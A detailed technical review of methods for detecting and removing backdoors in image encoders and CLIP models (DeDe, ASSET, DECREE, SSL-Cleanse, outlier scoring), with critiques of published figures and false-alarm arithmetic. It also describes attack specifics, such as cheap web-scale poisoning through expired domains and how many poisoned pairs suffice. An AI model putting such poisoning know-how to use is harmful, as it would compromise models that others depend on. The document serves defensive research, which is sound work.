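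Hou and colleagues presented DeDe at the 2025 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition and compared it with DECREE and ASSET. DeDe checks single images as they pass through a suspect encoder. It rebuilds each image from its embedding and flags the image if the result differs too much from the original.

Suppose a trigger moves a picture of a cat into the part of the embedding space where aeroplanes lie. A decoder that has learned which images normally belong there will tend to draw an aeroplane. But an embedding leaves out most of a picture's detail, so even a clean image is hard to rebuild from it. DeDe therefore also gives the decoder a few small pieces of the original, which supply colour and texture. From the triggered cat, the decoder might produce an aeroplane in the cat's colours or something unrecognisable.

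For an image $x$ and the suspect encoder $f$, the reconstruction error is

$$\ell(x) = \big\| x - h_d\big(f(x),\, h_e(M_\alpha \odot x)\big) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $M_\alpha$ hides a share $\alpha$ of the image, $h_e$ is a small network that encodes the visible pieces, and $h_d$ is the decoder. Hou and colleagues leave $f$ unchanged and train $h_e$ and $h_d$ to minimise this error on unlabelled images. These can come from the encoder's training data, even if up to 1% of the images are poisoned, or from a public dataset. Training on 50,000 images took 71 minutes on one graphics card.

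DeDe normally hides 90% of the image during training and 99% during testing. If the pieces are 4 × 4 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 64 of them. The decoder receives about six in training and at most one in testing, so it has to rely on the embedding. The trigger is also likely to be fully or mostly hidden.

DeDe flags an image if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average training error. Hiding more of the image during testing makes clean images harder to reconstruct as well, so the factor of 1.5 has to allow for both this and the normal variation between images.

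Hou and colleagues say that DeDe needs no prior information about the encoder or the trigger, but they changed its settings for CTRL. They reduced the hidden share in training from 90% to 75% and added embeddings of random noise images to cover the outlying region where they had found CTRL's triggered images. A defender who did not suspect CTRL would have no reason to make these changes, and should probably expect a worse result.

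### DECREE and ASSET in DeDe's tests

Hou and colleagues used 10,000 test images for each attack, first with half of them triggered and then with 1% triggered. The encoders were ResNet-18 networks, and DeDe trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the AUC, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Attack | Triggered share | ASSET TPR / FPR | ASSET AUC | DeDe TPR / FPR | DeDe AUC |
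|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 50% | 84.9% / 4.0% | 0.978 | 93.1% / 6.9% | 0.981 |
| | 1% | 100% / 25.0% | 0.901 | 92.0% / 8.3% | 0.978 |
| CTRL | 50% | 89.6% / 30.2% | 0.799 | 87.2% / 12.8% | 0.912 |
| | 1% | 31.1% / 91.0% | 0.799 | 90.0% / 19.3% | 0.898 |
| DRUPE | 50% | 94.7% / 27.6% | 0.858 | 97.6% / 2.4% | 0.997 |
| | 1% | 94.8% / 27.6% | 0.858 | 98.5% / 3.1% | 0.998 |

DeDe has the higher AUC in every row, although the two detectors are practically equal for BadEncoder with half the images triggered. DeDe did nearly as well when it was trained on STL-10 instead. Its lowest AUC there was 0.853, for CTRL with 1% of the images triggered. Hou and colleagues call STL-10 out-of-distribution data, but it closely resembles CIFAR-10.

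AUC is the better basis for comparison, because DeDe's TPR and FPR do not seem to come from its stated threshold. In the three tests with half the images triggered, the two rates add up to exactly 100%, which happens when a detector flags exactly half the images. A threshold based on the training error would be unlikely to do that three times, so Hou and colleagues probably set the threshold using the share of triggered images, which a defender would not know.

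With 1% of the images triggered, DeDe caught 90 of CTRL's 100 triggered images and also flagged about 1,900 clean ones.

ASSET's false positive rate for CTRL is the largest departure from its authors' results. Pan and colleagues reported 0.69% with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, while Hou and colleagues found 30.2%. The tests differ in several ways:

- Half the images carried the trigger in the test by Hou and colleagues, which is the most that ASSET allows for. Pan and colleagues poisoned 1%.
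- Hou and colleagues trained ASSET for ten epochs, found its performance unstable, and reported the best epoch. This choice favours ASSET, since a defender could not tell which epoch was best.
- Their CTRL encoder was less accurate on clean images, at 74%, compared with 85% for the one that Pan and colleagues used.

Three of the ASSET results also look wrong. For CTRL with 1% triggered, a TPR of 31.1% and an FPR of 91.0% are incompatible with the reported AUC of 0.799, because a detector with those rates can have an AUC of at most about 0.37. Hou and colleagues almost certainly swapped the two rates. For both CTRL and DRUPE, the AUC with 1% triggered matches the AUC with 50% triggered to three decimal places, although Hou and colleagues say that they also changed the share in ASSET's training data. Separate runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so the 1% results may not independently confirm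 the 50% results.

ASSET's attack success rates (ASRs) after filtering don't match its detection rates either. Hou and colleagues count a flagged test image as a failed attack, so if ASSET flags 94.7% of DRUPE's triggered images, the ASR can be at most 5.3%. They report 53.7%. They also report 55.3% for BadEncoder, where the limit is 15.1%, and 49.3% for CTRL, where it is 10.4%. They may have used a different cut-off for this part of the test. DeDe's ASRs are consistent with its detection rates, at 1.3% for BadEncoder, 4.8% for CTRL and 2.1% for DRUPE.

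These problems make it hard to say how much worse ASSET is than DeDe, but ASSET's higher false-alarm rate is still a concern.

The comparison is less informative about DECREE, which judges encoders, so Hou and colleagues had to devise a way to score images with it. They used the distance between the trigger that DECREE had reconstructed and the same area of each image. The resulting AUCs for BadEncoder and DRUPE, between 0.34 and 0.37, are worse than guessing, but they measure this substitute score, not DECREE's own test. When DECREE was applied to encoders, it flagged the one with BadEncoder but not the one with DRUPE, which is consistent with Tao and colleagues' report that DRUPE bypasses DECREE.

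Some later papers also misstate what DECREE needs. Hou and colleagues write that its shadow dataset contains triggered images, but Feng and colleagues use clean ones. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) counts DECREE among methods that depend heavily on the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues prefer a small subset of that data, but DECREE also separated clean from backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders using STL-10 images.

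### Newer detectors

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 also check single inputs instead of searching for a trigger. *TrojanDec* (2025) needs no dataset, and when it identifies a triggered image, it tries to remove the trigger. These methods make no assumption about trigger size, which helps against attacks like CTRL, but they can raise an alarm only when a triggered image arrives.

Like DeDe, *DEFUSE* rebuilds the image, but it uses a different decoder and a different comparison. The decoder is adapted from a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise step by step. A small added layer converts the suspect encoder's embedding into the kind of input the generator normally gets from a text prompt. Training adjusts this layer and the parts of the generator that process the prompt, and leaves the rest unchanged.

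DEFUSE then passes the original and the rebuilt image through a trusted public encoder, such as DINOv2, and compares the two embeddings. DeDe compares pixels, which can mislead because two pictures of the same dog from different angles have very different pixels. For DEFUSE, the rebuilt image only needs to show a dog. DEFUSE reports substantially outperforming existing detectors, both on poisoned data and on encoders that an attacker has modified directly.

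A related method in *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does not use the rebuilt image. It passes each input through the suspect encoder and several trusted ones, then checks whether the embeddings are compatible. This relies on the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to agree on which images are similar. If the trusted encoders place a picture among frogs and the suspect encoder places it among trucks, the disagreement is evidence of tampering.

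The embeddings of different encoders are not directly comparable, so the method trains a small network to bring them into a common space. With $K$ trusted encoders, the compatibility score is

$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h^s, h^{r_k}) + \beta$$

Here $h^s$ and $h^{r_k}$ are the converted embeddings from the suspect encoder and the $k$-th trusted one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. The network learns to give a high score when all the embeddings come from the same image, and a low score when the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different image. The defender doesn't need labels or triggered images.

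Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the errors. Let $\gamma$ be the difference between the average value of $E$ for mismatched embeddings and its average for matched ones, and let $\kappa$ measure how widely the values spread around each average. If extreme values are rare enough and the threshold lies halfway between the averages, each type of error has a probability of at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

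When the difference is four times the spread, this is about 13.5%, and when it is six times the spread, about 1.1%.

The bound applies to embeddings taken from randomly chosen other images, but an attacker chooses where a backdoored embedding goes. If the trigger moves a frog image's embedding only part of the way towards the truck embeddings, it may still agree fairly well with the trusted encoders, and the bound does not show how often the detector would catch it. The proof therefore supports the approach but does not guarantee that it will detect any particular attack. The empirical evidence is broader, since Chen and colleagues report tests on more than ten attacks, including patch and frequency triggers.

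The method also assumes that the trusted encoders are clean. Using several helps if their training data are independent. But if the suspect and trusted encoders all learned from poisoned images that an attacker posted on the open web, they could all make the same mistake, and their agreement would hide the backdoor.

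## Do these detectors work on image-text models such as CLIP?

DECREE is the only one of the three main detectors whose developers tested it on CLIP, where it detected 69 of 72 backdoored image encoders. Pan and colleagues did not test ASSET on CLIP, and Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse only on encoders trained on images alone. For a developer who has the image-text pairs, the best-supported method is a newer one from *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), which finds poisoned pairs by looking for images whose embeddings lie unusually far from their neighbours.

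### What captions change

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image embeddings $z^x$ and caption embeddings $z^t$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_j^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_k^t)/\tau)}-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_k^x,z_k^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,z_k^t)/\tau)}$$

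The left-hand sum rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand sum rewards it for matching each caption to its own image. Carlini and Terzis's attack uses this loss to move patched images towards captions that contain the target phrase.

The model could also reduce this loss by moving the captions' embeddings towards the patched images, which would not help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis prevent this by using many different captions for the same target, because it is easier for the model to change how it embeds one recurring patch than to change the embeddings of hundreds of sentences.

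For their backdoor, the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than the 0.01% share. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and three million pairs. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew past a million. They did not test larger datasets, so an attacker might need anywhere from a few hundred to 40,000 poisoned pairs (0.01%) for CLIP's 400 million. Larger models were also easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in a model with one million parameters but worked consistently in one with 30 million.

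Such an attack is cheap because the curators of web-scale datasets usually distribute links instead of images, and anyone who buys an expired domain can change what its links return. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 to poison 0.01% of a dataset this way and $10,000 to poison 0.1%.

### DECREE on CLIP's image encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on encoders whose trigger was a 24 × 24 white patch, which covers about 1% of a 224 × 224 image. DECREE detected all 36 encoders whose target was an image and 33 of the 36 whose target was a word in a set of captions.

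| Target word | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "priority" (a traffic sign) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| "one" (a house number) | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| "truck" | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to the captions. The attacker put the target word into 18 caption templates, such as "a blurry photo of a one", so triggered images have several targets and their embeddings cluster less tightly than they would around a single target image. But the attacks on "priority" and "truck" used the same templates, so this doesn't explain why all the misses involved "one". That may be chance, since three misses distributed at random among the 36 encoders would all share a target word about 9% of the time.

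The caption attacks may also have been weaker than the image attacks. The minimum ASR of 99% applied only to image targets. For captions, Feng and colleagues required a z-score above 2.5 on Carlini and Terzis's measure of backdoor strength, which is the difference in average similarity between triggered and ordinary images, in standard deviations. (The printed definition divides by the variance, but the reported values fit only the standard deviation.) In Carlini and Terzis's own model, ordinary images had a similarity of about 0.1 and triggered images 0.78, which was five standard deviations higher. On that scale, a z-score of 2.5 corresponds to a similarity of 0.44, far below the 0.99 that DECREE's search requires. DECREE still detected most of these encoders, which suggests that its search often finds a more effective pattern than the attacker's.

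The false positive rate is much less certain than the detection rate. DECREE raised no false alarms on 12 clean encoders, but with so few encoders the true rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The encoders were also not independent, because Feng and colleagues made them all by fine-tuning OpenAI's ResNet-50. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often DECREE would flag a clean CLIP model with another design or other training data. Hou and colleagues later used a vision transformer, and DECREE flagged their one CLIP encoder with a patch backdoor.

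All these triggers were patches, which matters more for CLIP than for image-only encoders. Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of CLIP's image-text pairs with WaNet, an image-warping trigger that failed on Feng and colleagues' image-only encoder, and reached an ASR of 83.8%. In CLIP, captions can serve as the target label that image-only training lacks. Global triggers such as WaNet are therefore a practical threat to CLIP, and DECREE is poorly suited to finding them because it searches for a small patch.

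### What ASSET and SSL-Cleanse would need

Pan and colleagues excluded CLIP because its training needs text as well as images. ASSET's detector could run on the images alone, since its loss needs no labels, but it could not detect a mismatch between an image and its caption, such as a patched picture of a dog paired with a caption about bananas. To use that evidence, the detector would need image-caption pairs both as input and in the clean base set.

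Low poisoning rates are another obstacle for ASSET. With batches of 128 images and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about one batch in 80 contains a poisoned image. ASSET's inner loop would usually have no poisoned images to find, and would pass on clean but unusual ones instead. A representative base set would also be harder to assemble for a web scrape.

SSL-Cleanse's problems with large, unbalanced collections would also apply to CLIP's data. A defender could replace SSL-Cleanse's clusters with a list of captions and search for a trigger for each one, but would have to guess a caption close to the attacker's phrase.

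### Finding poisoned pairs by their isolation

Huang and colleagues train CLIP on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so the model learns any backdoor the data contains. They then draw random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs and measure how isolated each image's embedding is from the other images and the captions in its batch. The defender does not need a clean base set or knowledge of the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate.

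The method exploits the rarity of poisoned images. These images share the trigger, so their embeddings cluster away from those of clean images. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random batch seldom contains two poisoned images, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are usually clean images that are far from it.

The simplest score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, written $k\text{-dist}$, with $k$ set to 16. This can mistake an ordinary image from a sparse part of the embedding space for a poisoned one. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares an image $q$ with its own neighbours:

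$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. If the 16th neighbour of $q$ is 0.9 away, and each neighbour's own 16th neighbour is 0.6 away, the score is 1.5. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to the power of the local dimension, an estimate of how fast the number of points grows with distance. If that dimension is 8, the same image scores about 26.

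The density filters that Li and colleagues tried on SimCLR data did the reverse and flagged images with unusually close neighbors. Both approaches can work because poisoned images are close to one another and far from the rest. Their closeness stands out when 1% of the data is poisoned and the detector examines the whole dataset, while their distance from other images stands out in a small sample with very little poison.

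### How well it works, and at what cost

Huang and colleagues tested the scores on the 2.3 million captioned web images they could still download from the Conceptual Captions (CC3M) dataset. The target was "banana". The table gives the ASR before any filtering and the AUC of two of the scores, for two kinds of image encoder. "Blend" overlays a faint picture of Hello Kitty on the whole image. In the "correct captions" attack, the patch appears only on images whose captions already mention bananas.

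| Trigger | ResNet-50: ASR | $k$-dist AUC | DAO AUC | Transformer: ASR | $k$-dist AUC | DAO AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Patch, correct captions | 95.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 19.0% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| WaNet | 83.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 12.2% | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Blend | 75.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 36.2% | 78.3% | 86.8% |

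The attacker poisoned 0.01% of the pairs for the patch on the ResNet-50, 0.07% for the attack with correct captions, and 0.1% in the other cases. Carlini and Terzis reached an ASR of only about 50% when they poisoned 0.01% of the pairs. They took their captions from the training data, whereas Huang and colleagues filled in templates like those used in zero-shot classification, which may explain the difference.

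Detection also worked well on the trigger from *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, with an AUC of 99.9% on the ResNet-50. That trigger had largely evaded ASSET, but the tests are not equivalent because Huang and colleagues combined it with false captions.

Results were worse on the transformer, especially for DAO, the more refined score. With the blended trigger, DAO had to flag 72% of the clean images to catch 95% of the poisoned ones, while plain $k$-dist had to flag 0.07%. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training whatever encoder the developer wants. This is possible because the method produces a cleaner dataset.

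The attack that only adds patches to real pictures of bananas is the hardest to detect, presumably because those images have clean banana pictures as neighbours. On RedCaps, another web collection, it had an ASR of 94.9%, and the best detection AUC was 89.3%.

Even a detector with a very high AUC flags many clean pairs when so few are poisoned. For the patch on the ResNet-50, a DAO threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned pairs also flags 0.28% of the clean ones. Filtering 2.3 million pairs at that threshold would remove about 219 of the 230 poisoned pairs and about 6,400 clean ones.

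Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the ResNet-50 model from scratch. The attack success rate (ASR) fell below 1% for most attacks, to 9.6% for a trigger that imitates a photo filter, and to 15.0% for the three triggers with different targets. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (from 17.0% to 16.2% for the patch attack), in part because many of the discarded images were already useless, such as placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. Accuracy was low throughout because these are small research models. Adding an image-only training objective brought the ASR to 0.3% or less for every attack.

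Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or about one GPU-hour. Training the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings took roughly another 100 GPU-hours, and retraining on the filtered data takes about as long. On CC12M, which is several times larger, training took 400 GPU-hours per attack and detection remained good, with an AUC of 99.5% for the patch.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, DAO's AUC fell to 64.9%, and raising $k$ from 16 to 256 restored it to almost 100%. The drop fits the isolation argument, because with heavier poisoning the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image should be poisoned too. But the argument does not explain why DAO still reached 99.7% with $k$ at 16 when the rate was 5%, since a batch of 2,048 then contains about 100 poisoned images.

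Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and penalises high outlier scores on poisoned images. Detection got slightly better, which they think is because a poisoned image would have to look ordinary in an impossible number of random batches. This was only one test, and it isn't very realistic for an attacker who only poisons data. Such an attacker can already make detection harder by using correct captions.

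### A backdoor that nobody planted

Using the same scores, Huang and colleagues found what they consider an accidental backdoor in CC3M. The top-ranked images included near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These pictures appear 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the dataset, which is more than an attacker needs for a patch backdoor.

To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that moves arbitrary images towards the caption's embedding $z^t$:

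$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; -\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x'), z^t\big) + \alpha \|m\|_1 + \beta\big(\mathrm{TV}(m) + \mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\big)$$

This is Neural Cleanse's search with a caption as the target instead of a class. $f_I$ is the image encoder, $x'$ is the stamped image, and TV penalises abrupt changes between adjacent pixels. The printed formula omits the minus sign, and without it the search would push images away from the caption.

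The resulting pattern had an ASR of 92.4% on their own model. A pattern found the same way reached 98.9% on a ResNet-50 model that OpenCLIP had trained on CC12M and released. If correct, this is serious, because an attacker could use such a pattern as a trigger without having poisoned anything.

A search of this kind can also produce a pattern that exploits ordinary weaknesses of the model, so Huang and colleagues repeated it on their own model with the caption "a photo of great white shark". Two attempts reached 45.4% and 13.1%. However, the comparison favours the cake, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and used a caption that occurs word for word hundreds of times in the data, while the shark searches started from random noise. Starting the shark searches from a picture of a shark would have been fairer.

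*Assimilation Matters* (2025) also reports that OpenAI's official CLIP model has natural features that behave like backdoors. The paper's detector, AMDET, separates these features from planted backdoors by examining how the loss changes around each one. Without such a step, a scanner could flag a model that nobody has attacked.

### DeDe on CLIP

DeDe rebuilds images from their embeddings and flags those with large errors, so it needs neither captions nor the training pairs. Hou and colleagues tested it on two backdoored CLIP encoders, one with the patch backdoor of Carlini and Terzis and one from BadCLIP, an attack that fits a barely visible trigger to the model and survives some existing defences. They trained DeDe on ImageNet or, for the last column, on STL-10.

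| Attack | Triggered share | ASSET TPR / FPR | ASSET AUC | DeDe TPR / FPR | DeDe AUC | DeDe AUC, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 50% | 30.0% / 0.0% | 0.555 | 100% / 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | 1% | 54.4% / 47.8% | 0.555 | 100% / 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | 50% | 99.8% / 49.4% | 0.773 | 85.0% / 14.9% | 0.925 | 0.798 |
| | 1% | 100% / 25.0% | 0.943 | 84.0% / 19.4% | 0.903 | 0.936 |

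DeDe separated the patched images perfectly, while ASSET did little better than guessing. The rebuilt images lost a grid of pixels but otherwise resembled the originals, and the missing pixels were enough to produce a large error. DeDe's design would suggest that the images turn into pictures of the target, but they did not. ASSET had a higher AUC than DeDe on BadCLIP when 1% of the images contained the trigger and DeDe was trained on ImageNet.

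*BackdoorIDS* criticises DeDe for depending heavily on auxiliary images that resemble the encoder's training data. The BadCLIP rows give mixed support for this. Switching to STL-10 lowered the AUC when half the images were triggered but raised it when 1% were, so some of the variation may be noise.

The BadCLIP encoder is an odd test case because a classifier trained on it with clean data had an ASR of 11.7%, close to the 10.2% for an encoder without a backdoor. The ASR rose to 98.3% only when 1% of the classifier's training images also carried the trigger. The backdoor may be stronger in zero-shot use, as Carlini and Terzis found with their own attack, but Hou and colleagues measured only trained classifiers. With DeDe as a filter, they report an ASR of 30.5%, about twice the maximum possible with a TPR of 85.0%.

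### Backdoors outside the image encoder

A CLIP model can also have a backdoor triggered by text, which a scan of its image encoder cannot detect. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE cannot search for text triggers. AMDET inspects the text encoder of a model that an untrusted party has fine-tuned. When a sentence contains the trigger, a backdoored text encoder produces very similar representations for all the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words). This is the text counterpart of the similarity between images that DECREE looks for. An AMDET scan takes about five minutes on a consumer graphics card and requires no knowledge of the training data, the trigger or the target.

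*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) addresses attackers who leave both encoders intact. Developers often adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, in which they learn the input to the text encoder from examples instead of writing captions by hand. If they outsource this step, an attacker can shift the text embeddings so that a triggered image matches the wrong class, while the image's embedding hardly changes. Scanning the encoder would miss this backdoor because the encoder itself is clean. CLIP-Inspector searches for a trigger in the complete prompt-tuned classifier, using images from outside the classifier's task.

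Other defences work while the model is in use or try to repair it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists BDetCLIP, which checks incoming images by contrasting their responses to different text prompts, and CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the model to weaken the link between trigger and target. *BackdoorIDS* notes that BadCLIP has exposed limits of CleanCLIP. The BackdoorIDS detector needs only the incoming image and the encoder, so it would suit a defender without images like those in the training data.

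Many larger vision-language models, some of which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP's image encoder as a fixed component. If the weights are public, a defender can extract the encoder and scan it with DECREE. Otherwise, according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), defenders typically lack the parameters, the gradients and clean validation data. DECREE needs gradients and DeDe needs embeddings, so neither can run on a system that returns only text. Even when a defender has the weights, the reported results may not carry over, because the ASRs for DECREE, DeDe and the outlier scores all come from classification. A trigger that makes a classifier label a ship as a truck may have a different effect on a written description of the same picture.

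## Which detector can a given defender use, and what is a positive result worth?

Someone who downloads an encoder can scan it with DECREE or SSL-Cleanse, but would need the training images to use ASSET. A laboratory that trains its own encoder can use all three. If one encoder in 100 has a backdoor, most of DECREE's flags and nearly all of SSL-Cleanse's will be false alarms, based on the error rates in their papers.

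### Access and cost

| | DECREE | SSL-Cleanse | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | The encoder's weights | The encoder's weights | The whole training set and the training method |
| Extra images | 1,000 unlabelled | Unlabelled, 5% to 10% of the training-set size | About 1,000 unlabelled, known to be clean |
| Reported time | 0.26 to 0.33 minutes | About 20 minutes | 30 minutes to train a model on the suspect data, 30 for the detector |
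| What the time covers | CIFAR-10 encoders | ImageNet-100 encoders, 10% sample | CIFAR-10, supervised training |
| Hardware | Not stated | Two RTX 3090 cards | One 2080 Ti card |

The times are not directly comparable. At the usual width of 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. SSL-Cleanse also runs 200 searches on an encoder with 100 clusters, so its 20 minutes works out to at most six seconds per search. DECREE's single search took 16 to 20 seconds on the smaller images, and Feng and colleagues give no times for ImageNet or CLIP encoders. All three papers first appeared in 2023, so newer hardware would be faster.

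Pan and colleagues timed ASSET only in supervised training, but its running time for encoders can be roughly estimated from *SSLDefender*. Zhang and colleagues needed 1,601 seconds for 100 passes of self-supervised training on CIFAR-10 with an RTX 4070 Ti. At that speed, the 600 passes that Pan and colleagues used would take about 2.7 hours. ASSET adds roughly one training run of this length for its feature extractor, plus the time for the detector, to the run the developer would do anyway.

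SSL-Cleanse's image requirement could be hard to meet for large encoders. If the defender needs 5% to 10% of the training set at any scale, that means 65,000 to 130,000 images for an ImageNet encoder and 20 to 40 million for CLIP. A smaller sample might be enough, but this has only been tested on small datasets, where it sometimes lowered detection. For CTRL with BYOL on CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues caught 38 of 50 backdoored encoders with a 10% sample and 28 with a 5% sample. False alarms hardly changed, going from eight of 50 clean encoders to seven.

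### How often a flag is right

The value of a flag depends on how common backdoors are among the encoders a defender scans. If a share $\pi$ of them has a backdoor, the probability that a flagged encoder really has one is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 encoders have a backdoor. With a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 12.3%, SSL-Cleanse would flag 75 of them and about 1,220 clean encoders, so about 6% of its flags would be correct. With a TPR of 99.1% and an FPR of 1.8%, DECREE would flag 99 backdoored encoders and about 178 clean ones, so about 36% would be correct. These results depend on the assumed share of backdoored encoders, and nobody knows the true share. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares.

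| Share of encoders with a backdoor | SSL-Cleanse flags that are right | DECREE flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% | 36% |
| 10% | 40% | 86% |
| 50% | 86% | 98% |

If encoders from anonymous accounts are more likely to be malicious than those from established laboratories, a flag on an anonymous upload is also more likely to be correct.

The table can't be used to rank the detectors, because their developers tested them on different attacks. DECREE's rates come mostly from tests on strong BadEncoder backdoors, whereas SSL-Cleanse's come from tests on SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, both of which DECREE missed. If half of the 100 backdoored encoders had backdoors of a kind that DECREE cannot detect, only about 22% of the encoders it flagged would have backdoors.

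DECREE's false positive rate also comes from tests on only 111 clean encoders, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 6%. If 1% of encoders are backdoored, between about 14% and more than 80% of the encoders DECREE flags could be backdoored.

### What a clean result rules out

In the same example, SSL-Cleanse would clear about 8,700 encoders, 25 of them backdoored, so a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.3%. A clean result from DECREE would lower it to about 0.01%, but only if every backdoor resembled those in DECREE's main tests. If DECREE missed half of the backdoors, the probability would fall only to about 0.5%.

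A clean result from DECREE is good evidence only that the encoder has no strong backdoor with a patch trigger. SSL-Cleanse also looks for global triggers, but a clean result from it is weaker evidence if the defender's images do not include the attacker's target.

ASSET flags individual images, so the developer needs to know how many poisoned ones it might have missed. In supervised tests, Pan and colleagues counted a defence as failed if more than 30 poisoned images remained, because they found that this many could still produce an attack success rate above 30%. A filter that catches 95% of poisoned images leaves 30 if the attacker has poisoned 600.

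### Someone who downloads an encoder

Someone who downloads an encoder can start with DECREE, which needs few images and little time. If they also have a large and varied collection of images, they can use SSL-Cleanse to look for some of the backdoors that DECREE misses. Building a classifier on the encoder and scanning the classifier instead is slower and can still fail. In a timing test by Feng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse missed one backdoored encoder, even though the classifier's task included the attacker's target.

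If an equally good encoder is available, the simplest response to a flag is to discard the flagged encoder and download the other one, even if the flag is probably wrong. Otherwise, the downloader can stamp the recovered pattern on some labelled images and run them through their own classifier. If the classifier puts most of them in one wrong class, an attacker could use the pattern, whether or not anybody planted it.

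The other option is to repair the encoder, which took SSL-Cleanse about seven minutes on the same two cards. After repair, the ASR averaged 0.3% on ImageNet-100, which is the figure in Zheng and colleagues' abstract, and 1.2% on CIFAR-10. They also tested classifiers built for other tasks on a CIFAR-10 encoder. Repairing the encoder reduced the ASR from 36.6% to 1.8% on STL-10 and from 38.3% to 1.0% on GTSRB, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. However, GTSRB consists of traffic signs and has no class in common with CIFAR-10, so it is unclear what counted as a successful attack there.

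DECREE's recovered pattern seems much less useful for repair. When Zhang and colleagues used it in their own repair method, the ASR of a BadEncoder backdoor fell only from 96.8% to 35.2%. In a separate test, the best of three arbitrary patterns reduced the ASR to 41.4%. A pattern can evidently be good enough for detection without capturing enough of the backdoor to remove it.

With their own recovered trigger, they report an ASR of 1.9% and an accuracy gain of 6.5 percentage points. The gain is probably an error, because the figures before repair match those of a SimCLR encoder elsewhere in the paper, while the figures after repair match those of a BYOL encoder. After repair, the SimCLR encoder had an ASR of 2.0% and almost no change in accuracy, so their trigger still has an advantage over DECREE's pattern.

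The repair took 174 seconds, about a ninth of the time for 100 passes of retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning took only 57 seconds, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy from 83.2% to 50.2% and still left an attack success rate of 13.3%. The repair worked less well without images from the original dataset. Repairing CIFAR-10 encoders with STL-10 images left attack success rates of 8.2% for BadEncoder and 15.2% for SSL-Backdoor, compared with about 2% for both with CIFAR-10 images. On CLIP's image encoder, the repair reduced accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. These results need independent confirmation, given the repeated standard deviations elsewhere in the paper.

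A downloader cannot fully check a repair either. Researchers measure the remaining ASR with the attacker's real trigger, but the downloader has only the recovered one. If the encoder has a second backdoor or the recovered trigger is a poor match for the real one, the repaired encoder may pass the downloader's test and still be unsafe.

### A hub that screens uploads

A model hub could run DECREE on 10,000 small encoders in about 50 hours, at 0.3 minutes each. SSL-Cleanse would take about 139 days on two GPUs, at 20 minutes each. The hub would also need suitable images for encoders whose training data it may not know.

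False alarms are a bigger problem for a hub than for a downloader. At a backdoor share of 1%, about 178 of the 277 encoders DECREE flags would be clean, so automatic removal would mostly affect honest uploaders. Sending flagged encoders for review would make more sense. If the hub acted only on encoders that both detectors flagged, about 77% of those flags would be right, assuming the detectors' errors were independent. But both detectors look for unusually small triggers, so they may well make the same mistakes. The hub would also miss any backdoor that only one of them can find.

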